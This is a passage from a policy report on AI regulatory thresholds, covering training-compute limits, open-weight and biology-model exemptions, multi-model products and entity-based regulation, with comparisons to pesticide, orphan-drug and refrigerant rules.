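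The developer pays for this computation with every answer, so whether a smaller training run saves computation overall depends on how much the model is used. Suppose a lab trains with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, which saves 9 × 10^25, and the smaller model needs an extra 2 × 10^15 FLOP for each answer. The extra computation would cancel the saving after 45 billion answers. A popular assistant that gives 500 million answers a day would reach that number in 90 days, while a specialist tool that gives a million a day would take more than a century. A company with a mass-market product therefore has a commercial reason to use more computation in training, whatever the threshold.

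Distillation produces small models that are cheaper and faster to run, so companies would use it even without compute thresholds. A company that distils its own large model has usually already exceeded the threshold with that model, so distillation lets it avoid few regulatory duties.

How much compute a distilled model has used depends on whether the larger model's training counts. If a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP training a small model on the outputs of one that took 10^26, the total is 5 × 10^24 without the larger model's training and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also think the Act's phrase "cumulative compute" needs further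 clarification.

According to Epoch AI, small open models that run on a personal computer will probably make whatever frontier models can do widely available in less than a year. Distillation presumably contributes, but so do better data and model designs, and Epoch AI's finding doesn't separate their effects.

### How the line drifts

If training efficiency triples every year, a rate often assumed for language models, then after two years a run of 10^25 FLOP would match one that used 9 × 10^25 at the start. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At this rate, a developer could match it with less than 10^25 after about eight months, and with about 8 × 10^23 after three years.

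Individual models suggest that the drift is real, even if its exact speed is uncertain. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but in Epoch's test of its benchmark method it scored like models trained with 4.6 times as much. Outside estimates put the pre-training compute of later Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

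AI research would have shifted toward efficiency, distillation and post-training without any compute threshold. Researchers were making training more efficient before legislators set thresholds, and a lab planning a training run of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP gains as much from efficiency as one planning a run near 10^25. Thresholds could only have changed the pace of the shift. Testing whether they did would require comparing the rate of improvement before and after 2023, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 would make any acceleration hard to interpret.

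### Other reasons for smaller training runs

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch's explanation for the drop doesn't involve regulation, although a compute threshold might cause a similar shift. Epoch says post-training offered better returns, and scaling it up on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for. OpenAI also faced pressure from rivals, since Anthropic's models had been better at coding.

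California's law took effect nearly five months after GPT-5 came out, which supports this explanation. OpenAI also already had several models above the European threshold, so making one smaller model would have done little to reduce its duties. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which would be odd if OpenAI were trying to keep its models small. But Epoch is inferring all of this from outside the company.

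OpenAI's spending on research and development compute also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Experiments help a developer find methods that let a later run use less compute, so the compute used in a final run can fall while total research effort rises.

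Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the GPT trend, would have used about half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for answering users. The article isn't independent support for Epoch's view, since it relies on an Epoch analyst and the same research.

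AI chips have remained in short supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, their share of newly sold computing power would double every year, which can't continue for long. Chip supply would therefore push developers toward efficiency even without legislation.

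Chinese developers face a tighter limit, because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Scarcity gives these developers a strong reason to save compute, as Hicks's theory predicts, so export controls may have redirected research more than any threshold on models. Like a fuel tax, they raise the cost of an input whatever the size of the model.

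Export controls do not fully explain the shift either. Epoch's mid-2025 list includes four Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP, and it finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. American companies with far more chips also turned to reasoning models. The returns to post-training are the most likely common cause, since they attracted developers on both sides of the controls. No evidence so far suggests that compute thresholds have had more than a minor influence.

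### Whether to keep compute as the line

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that they are imperfect. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is still the best available proxy because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it targets the rules at the companies with the most money. They concede that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, and would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular updates. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, and Leonie Koessler had argued earlier that compute should be a first filter and shouldn't by itself decide what safeguards a model needs.

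*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also finds compute perhaps the most attractive cost-based measure, but says legislators shouldn't use it alone, partly because different types of model need very different amounts. Epoch's list supports this, since it contains no image generators, even though some of the best were on sale by mid-2025. The report adds that compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

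According to Ansari, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk because much depends on how people use a model after training. Ansari concludes that the thresholds are still useful for a first screening but that regulators also need rules for the stage after training.

Much of this disagreement comes down to what the line is for. If it should mark a fixed level of ability, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it should mark the frontier, it has to rise with the largest runs. Starting from 10^25, with efficiency tripling and the largest runs growing fivefold each year, the two aims give:

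| Years later | Line for a fixed level of ability | Line for the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

After two years the falling and rising thresholds are 225 times apart, and a threshold that stays at 10^25 neither covers a constant level of ability nor follows the frontier. A falling threshold would remove the regulatory advantage of a more efficient method, because models of the same ability would face the same duties however little compute they took. A rising threshold would release developers who stay behind the leaders from those duties, including developers whose models are as capable as the ones the law first covered. The falling threshold would cover far more developers, many of them small, which may be why Erben and colleagues prefer to follow the frontier.

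European politicians have mostly discussed raising it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption of risk. Applying different thresholds to the 25 estimates on Epoch's mid-2025 list shows what a change might do:

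| Threshold | Models covered | Of which made by Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 0 |

Mistral, a French company, is the only EU developer on the list. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered about as many models as Erben and colleagues recommend, none of them European. The counts are out of date, and eight models without estimates could raise the count in any row. Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so any fixed threshold will soon cover far more than 20.

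The Commission's 2026 priorities included reviewing the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it still hadn't committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

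If the Commission raises the threshold, the change will provide a better test of avoidance than any available now. When Japan changed its weight thresholds for cars, the clusters of cars at the old thresholds moved to the new ones. If developers have been holding models just under 10^25, some should soon release larger models that stay under the new figure. Outside researchers would struggle to detect this because their compute estimates may be off by a factor of 3. The Commission could check more accurately because it can demand providers' records of the compute they used.

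## Open-weight, narrow and combined AI systems that fall outside the rules

Some AI products face lighter duties because of their type, regardless of how much compute their developers used. The EU exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork. Laws written for general-purpose models mostly leave out specialised ones, such as models that design proteins. A company can also build a product from several models and tools without any part of it exceeding a regulatory threshold.

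### What the EU's open-source exemption is worth

The EU's open-source exemption spares a provider only the technical documentation, and it requires the provider to give up some control over its model. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* explains that even a licence that charges only for use above a certain scale disqualifies a model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after the EU's duties began, and Epoch AI lists the model's licence as restricted. Moonshot probably lost the exemption by keeping those restrictions, which suggests it didn't value the exemption highly.

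The systemic-risk threshold should matter more. An open-weight developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on duties that are harder to meet for a model running on other people's computers. It can't patch every copy, for example, or watch how people use them. Epoch AI's estimates for recent open models are all below the line:

| Open-weight model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
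| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

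The models cluster too far below 10^25 to suggest avoidance, since a developer trying to stay under that threshold could have used nearly twice as much compute. Some of them also share a base model, so the table contains fewer than eight independent decisions. Limited chip supplies are a likelier explanation for the Chinese models. Most of the estimates could also be wrong by a factor of ten. Alibaba did keep a larger model, Qwen3-Max, closed, and Epoch speculatively estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^25. The threshold gives companies a reason to do this, but they often keep their strongest model closed anyway so that they can charge for it.

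Companies have reasons other than regulatory exemptions to release weights. A lesser-known developer can win users quickly by giving its model away, and those users pay for the chips that run it. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries because they offer a good trade-off between price and performance. DeepSeek was releasing its weights before the EU's duties began, and California's law has no open-weight exemption. The case that these exemptions have led developers to open their models is therefore weak.

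### How far open models trail closed ones

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a gap of 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at six to seven months, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release in June 2026, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

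Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which limits what rules for closed models can achieve. If a regulator restricts a dangerous ability only in closed models, a similar ability may soon be available in an open model that nobody can recall. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That exemption could become more valuable to developers than the EU's if the review starts to delay releases.

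### What users did when closed models went offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate them from other users, so it shut down Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable 5 returned after 19 days with stricter safety filters. In the same period, OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 vetted organisations, according to Forkast. It released the model to everyone in July after a government review, according to Hindustan Times' *‘The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust’*.

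Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days after the shutdown. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model almost matched leading American models at about a sixth of their cost, and that some experts thought the American restrictions had increased demand for it. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June.

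Much of that fall came before the shutdown. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates the rise of Chinese open models on OpenRouter from March, and Fortune reports that the four most-used models were already Chinese in the week of the suspension. Weekly estimates for June measure use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Week | All tokens | Anthropic's tokens | Tokens for Z.ai's GLM models |
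|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 0 |
| June 9–15 (Fable 5 launched, then withdrawn) | 29 trillion | 6.0 trillion | 0 |
| June 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| June 23–29 | 32 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 2.1 trillion |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.4 trillion tokens from its peak but stayed above its level before Fable 5. Its other models remained available, and many users probably went back to them. GLM gained about five times as much traffic as Anthropic lost, so most of GLM's users must have come from elsewhere or been new to the platform. Some former Fable 5 users may well have switched to GLM, but these totals don't show how many, or how much of GLM's growth was due to the suspension rather than the appeal of a cheap new model released days later.

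OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch models easily, and it misses companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Token counts exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. According to Forkast, Chinese models handled 46.4 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones 35.7 percent. If Chinese tokens cost a sixth as much, customers would still spend over four times as much on the American models.

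Chinese models probably became popular in the United States mainly because of their price. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) attributes their popularity to affordability and efficiency. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes large savings from open models on tasks they can already do, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Concerns about data security discourage some American companies from using Chinese models.

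The suspension may have had more effect on how companies plan. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, told reporters that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. A company that has seen a model disappear overnight has reason to keep an open-weight model ready, even if it rarely uses it. This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody seems to have compared organisations that kept access to GPT-5.6 with similar ones that had to wait.

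### Specialised biology models

A biological design tool is a model trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these tools to propose new enzymes or medicines, and many biosecurity researchers worry that they could also help someone design a harmful agent. They take far less compute to train than a leading chatbot. The table gives rounded published figures and the cost of renting chips, based on the same assumptions as before.

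| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind) | Predicting protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | $5,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM (BioMap and Tsinghua University) | Analysing and generating proteins | 6 × 10^23 | $1 million |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.8 million |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | Analysing and generating DNA | 2 × 10^24 | $3.4 million |

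President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a model trained primarily on biological sequence data if it used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, which generates DNA, used about 20 times the compute in the EU's guideline for general-purpose models, but the guideline covers only models that generate text, speech, images or video.

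A model can raise serious concerns while using too little compute to reach any current threshold, including the lower American one. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that a company's drug-discovery model, running on an ordinary in-house computer, proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours that software predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them, and a design is a long way from a weapon because producing and testing one takes laboratory skill and materials.

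There is no sign that developers chose biology models to avoid AI rules. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024, while the executive order was in force, after using about ten times the reporting threshold. Reporting took little effort, so the release is weak evidence of how developers would respond to heavier duties. A company that sells a general assistant would lose most of its customers by turning it into a specialised model. Avoiding the lower threshold would have been easier for developers of biology models, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. They could have mixed enough ordinary text into the training data to move from the 10^23 threshold to the 10^26 one.

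The main problem is a lack of oversight, which leaves safety to developers. For example, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, but other developers don't have to do the same. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition could also cover specialised models if Congress applied it to them.

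In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that a definition based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the developer under the rules. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the tests itself, but it would then need some other way to decide who must run them.

### Products built from several models

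Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, a powerful general agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has some. Together the models could create a risk that neither poses alone. Commercial products already combine models, though usually for ordinary reasons such as cost. At launch, for instance, when Fable 5's safety filters detected a sensitive request, they usually passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

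The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on that model, and the deployer, who uses the system at work. Suppose a ten-person company sells an office assistant that reads email, searches the web and makes payments.

| Part of the product | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A large lab's general model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the company rents | The lab has the systemic-risk duties |
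| An open model trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the company fine-tunes with 3 × 10^23 more | The original developer has the lighter duties. The company added 6 percent, well under a third, so it doesn't become a model provider |
| A small model that chooses which larger one answers each request | Too small and specialised to count as general-purpose |
| Search, memory and payment software | Not an AI model |
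| The finished assistant | The company is the system provider, with heavy duties only if the assistant has a high-risk use |
| A client that uses the assistant | A deployer, again with heavy duties only for high-risk uses |

The lab must evaluate its own model, but the company's software gives the assistant the power to spend a client's money, and nobody has to test the combination for systemic risk. If the company sold the assistant for screening job applicants, it would have the duties of a high-risk provider once those rules apply. If a client decided on its own to use the assistant that way, the client could become the responsible provider, even though it knows the least about how the assistant works.

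Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, find a similar gap after release. A provider whose model doesn't pose systemic risk has no duty to monitor it once it is on the market. The Act also doesn't require that provider and the companies that use its model to tell each other about serious incidents. If the fine-tuned open model in the example made a series of wrong payments, its original developer might never hear about them. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to other companies' models, were among the project's supporters, but the paper recommends more information sharing along the whole supply chain, which would also affect such platforms.

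Ansari reviews work by Kontosis, who argues that the Act puts duties on model developers but leaves responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved. Williams and colleagues favour using voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before directly regulating companies that adapt its model. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2024) lists combining components as a separate risk, because untraceable parts from outside suppliers can make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

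How regulators count compute could affect how developers build these products. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding open resources from a developer's total but counting the larger model used for distillation. Suppose a company starts from the open model above and adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. Its total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over the systemic-risk threshold, if the original training counts, and 6 × 10^24 if it doesn't. Excluding the original training spares small developers from being held responsible for someone else's training run, but it also makes open models more attractive to companies that want to stay under a threshold. No study seems to have tested whether companies choose their components for this reason.

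### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to companies based on their size. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. Drugs, by contrast, change little after approval, so it makes sense for the FDA to regulate each one separately.

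The proposal avoids some hard questions about compute. A law based on training compute must say, for example, whether it counts failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, the law may also have to say whether that system's compute counts toward the next model. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be regulated in one state and exempt in another. Spending is also hard to define, but legislators have more experience with company accounts.

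Under an entity rule, a large developer also gains nothing by dividing a model into several smaller ones, since all of its activities count. Regulators could ask for regular reports on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems without deciding what counts as a new model. They could also cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee stealing a valuable training method. Developers would instead have an incentive to keep their research budgets below the threshold. If the threshold were $1 billion, a company planning to spend $1.01 billion might trim its budget, but one planning to spend $3 billion probably wouldn't give up two thirds of its research to avoid a safety framework.

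A company might instead divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, for instance by treating firms under common control as one. They expect such attempts to be obvious because there are only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Foreign developers may be harder to monitor. Geo News notes that Z.ai hasn't disclosed what it spent on GLM-5.2, so an American regulator might not know whether Z.ai had passed the spending threshold.

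An entity rule would also miss small companies that combine AI models with other tools. The ten-person company in the example could add powerful tools to an open model while spending far less than $1 billion. A laboratory that trained a biology model for a few million dollars would also fall well below that amount, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not cover specialised systems. They accept that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, but they think regulators would still need it for the leading companies, whose most advanced systems may pose new kinds of risk.

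They write that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess or use capable models could threaten personal liberty, and would probably fail without close international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI, which would help whether the attacker's model came from a large lab or from a small company that built on an open model.

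## Using regulatory categories on purpose to steer toward safer designs

Companies tend to move toward whatever a rule treats lightly, so a government can try to steer them toward safer designs by regulating those designs more lightly. Regulators have used lighter treatment to steer the makers of pesticides, rare-disease drugs and refrigerants, and several researchers and legislators have proposed something similar for AI.

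### What a favoured category needs

A favoured category can steer companies toward safer designs only if its products are less dangerous than those outside it and membership is hard to fake. The privilege must also be worth more than the cost of a redesign, or companies will ignore it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safer design costs a company $6 million more than its usual one, a design that only looks safer costs $1 million more, and a company caught faking pays $20 million.

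| Value of the lighter category | Chance of getting caught | Gain from the safer design | Expected gain from faking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $4 million | $5 million | Fake |
| $20 million | 20% | $14 million | $15 million | Fake |
| $10 million | 30% | $4 million | $3 million | Redesign |
| $5 million | 30% | −$1 million | −$2 million | Stay in the heavier category |

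Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 30 percent makes the company honest, but doubling the reward does not. Neither change helps if the regulator rewards the wrong property, because honest companies will then redesign their products around that property.

### Faster review for reduced-risk pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency has to register a pesticide before anyone can sell it in the United States. In 1993 it began offering priority treatment to lower-risk products with new active ingredients, according to EPA's *Voluntary Reduced-Risk Pesticides Initiative*. A 1996 law required it to develop procedures for faster review.

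The U.S. Code (2022) gives the difference for a new ingredient used on food:

| | Review time | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | 36 months | $1,079,356 |
| Reduced-risk application | 27 months | $899,464 |

The fee saving of about $180,000 is trivial compared with the cost of developing a new pesticide, which industry surveys put at around $300 million. Reaching the market nine months earlier matters more, because a product that would earn $40 million a year gains $30 million in sales before its patent expires. EPA believes companies also use the status in marketing, although they can't put it on the label.

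Reduced-risk status is difficult to fake because companies must submit toxicity studies that agency scientists review. *The EPA Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program* (Fishel 2013) lists the hazards that mark a riskier alternative, including nerve damage, cancer, reproductive or developmental harm, and groundwater contamination. The EPA compares each proposed use with the pesticides already registered for that use. A company can therefore win the status most easily on a crop where the existing products are very toxic, even if its own product is only moderately safe. That is still an improvement for the crop, and unlike a fixed threshold, the standard for new applicants rises as safer products reach the market.

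The comparison covers only hazards that regulators know to look for. Neonicotinoid insecticides spread in the 1990s and 2000s partly because they were less toxic to people than the older organophosphates, and much of the evidence that they harm bees came later.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the faster review changed what companies develop. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, concluded in 1995 that pesticide regulation as a whole had encouraged less toxic products but reduced the number of new pesticides. Their study can't separate the effect of the faster review from that of the ordinary safety rules.

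Faster review is a weak reward for a product with a small market. In December 2023 the EPA set up a programme that gives companies developing new insecticides against disease-carrying insects a voucher for faster review of a different product (EPA, 2024, slides). The reward can therefore be large even if the insecticide earns little.

### The Orphan Drug Act

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 favours drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The category is based on neglect instead of safety, but companies have long both responded to it and gamed it. A qualifying drug gets seven years of exclusivity for the rare disease, a tax credit for clinical trials (50 percent of their cost until 2017, and 25 percent since) and usually a waiver of the FDA's application fee, now more than $4 million.

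Companies had developed only about ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act. By the end of 2022 the FDA had granted 882 orphan approvals covering 392 diseases, according to Fermaglich and Miller (2023) of the FDA. Advances in genetics account for some of that growth. Wesley Yin (2008) compared rare diseases with more common ones to estimate the Act's own effect, and found that it increased the yearly number of new trials for established rare diseases by 69 percent. The increase lasted for the less rare diseases but not for the rarest, where a tax credit couldn't make up for the lack of customers.

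Companies can also qualify by dividing a common disease into smaller patient groups. A disease with 900,000 patients is above the limit, but five groups of 180,000 would each fall below it. In a second study, Yin (2009) found that the Act increased trials for narrow subgroups of common diseases.

Some of these subgroups are medically real. Crizotinib, for example, works against the small share of lung cancers that have a particular genetic change, and there is little reason to give it to other patients. In 2013 the FDA clarified that a subgroup counts only if some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or how it works, makes it unsuitable for everyone else with the disease, so a company can't qualify by choosing an age range or stage of illness for convenience.

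A company can also meet the Act's criteria without dividing anything. In March 2020 the FDA granted orphan status to Gilead's remdesivir as a treatment for COVID-19, because fewer than 200,000 Americans had the disease at the time. Two days later, after public criticism, Gilead asked the agency to withdraw the status. The application could have been accurate even though COVID-19 was not expected to stay rare.

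A disease's rarity is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to whether companies would neglect it. Novartis's Gleevec, first approved for a rare leukaemia, went on to earn more than $4 billion a year. The Orphan Drug Act steered research very effectively toward diseases below its prevalence threshold, including some that companies might have found profitable without the Act's incentives.

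### The Montreal Protocol's refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol replaced refrigerants in stages, allowing less harmful substances as temporary substitutes and then scheduling those for removal too. Wealthy countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996 and had to end nearly all use of their first replacements, HCFCs, by 2020. Developing countries had until 2010 for CFCs and have until 2030 for HCFCs.

The treaty measures each substance by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential compares the heat a kilogram of a substance traps over 100 years with the heat a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps.

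| Refrigerant | Typical use | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators and car air conditioners | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Home air conditioners | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | Replaced CFC-12 | 0 | 1,430 |
| R-410A (a mixture of two HFCs) | Replaced HCFC-22 | 0 | 2,088 |
| HFO-1234yf | Replaces HFC-134a in cars | 0 | Under 5 |

HFC-134a was much better than CFC-12 for both the ozone layer and the climate, and it traps about 87 percent less heat per kilogram. R-410A was a regrettable substitution in climate terms, because each kilogram traps 15 percent more heat than the HCFC-22 it replaced. The ozone rules still rewarded companies for adopting it.

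Governments closed this gap in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cutting HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by the late 2040s. It measures HFCs by their warming effect, so a company benefits in proportion to how much it lowers its refrigerant's warming effect, with no threshold past which further reductions stop counting. The United States had taxed CFCs in a similar way since 1990, at $1.37 per pound multiplied by the chemical's ozone depletion potential. The newest refrigerants may cause a different problem. HFO-1234yf breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and the proposed European restriction on PFAS would cover this refrigerant.

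Some producers cheated, but scientists could detect it without access to the factories. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had supposedly stopped producing, had risen by about 25 percent after 2012. Scientists used air measurements to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

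Rewards tied to refrigerants have also backfired. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, as waste, and under the Kyoto Protocol they could earn carbon credits for destroying it. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian plants generated far more waste gas once they could earn these credits.

### Differential technology development

AI policy has no equivalent of the ozone depletion potential, so anyone proposing a favoured category must first choose what to measure. Entity-based regulation avoids that choice by placing duties on large developers, but it gives them no reason to prefer a safer design.

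*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest proposal. It argues that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The favoured technologies can make a risky technology safer, defend against its misuse or replace it. HFC-134a, for instance, was a replacement, while a method of detecting cyberattacks would defend against misuse.

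Nobody can directly measure the defining property, a technology's effect on the risk from other technologies, so a funder would have to rely on forecasts. A developer could formally qualify by presenting ordinary capability research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise with general ability and training compute, so a developer could do well on them by building a larger model.

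The principle seems more useful for dividing research money than for writing laws, because exempting a dangerous product may cause harm, while funding a useless project wastes only the grant.

### Liability and safe harbours

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more specific scheme in his essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Under the legal design in the essay's appendixes, developers of such systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm their systems cause even if they weren't negligent. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company.

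Developers of other systems could claim a safe harbour and face only ordinary liability, which in the United States usually requires proof of fault. A system would qualify if it was weak, narrow or passive, or if its developer could show that it was safe and controllable. The developer would normally have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to an agency or an accredited auditor. A system trained and run on little enough compute would also qualify, and its developer would need only credible estimates of that compute.

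The same three properties would determine the rules before release:

| System | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | A simple classifier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | AlphaFold, a self-driving car | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Strong in two | MuZero, a game-playing program | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
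| Strong in all three | Artificial general intelligence | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controls such as a shutdown switch |
| Above 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition would last until an international agreement lifted the cap.

The safe harbour is worth the difference between a developer's expected costs under strict liability and under ordinary liability. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. Strict liability would cost the developer an expected $10 million a year. If victims could prove fault in only one case out of five, ordinary liability would cost $2 million, so the harbour would be worth $8 million. But a company with only $1 billion to lose would have an expected cost of at most $1 million a year under strict liability, because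 it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The threat of liability is therefore weakest for small companies, as it was for small device makers in Rogers's study. Joint liability helps if a larger company shares responsibility, and Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence.

The compute safe harbour seems the hardest to abuse. It would apply only at or below a tenth of the caps, which for training means at most 10^26 FLOP, and a distilled model would have to count the compute of the larger model it learned from. The small distilled model in the earlier example would therefore be just over the limit. But discarded failed runs wouldn't count, so a developer could still use a lot of compute on trials.

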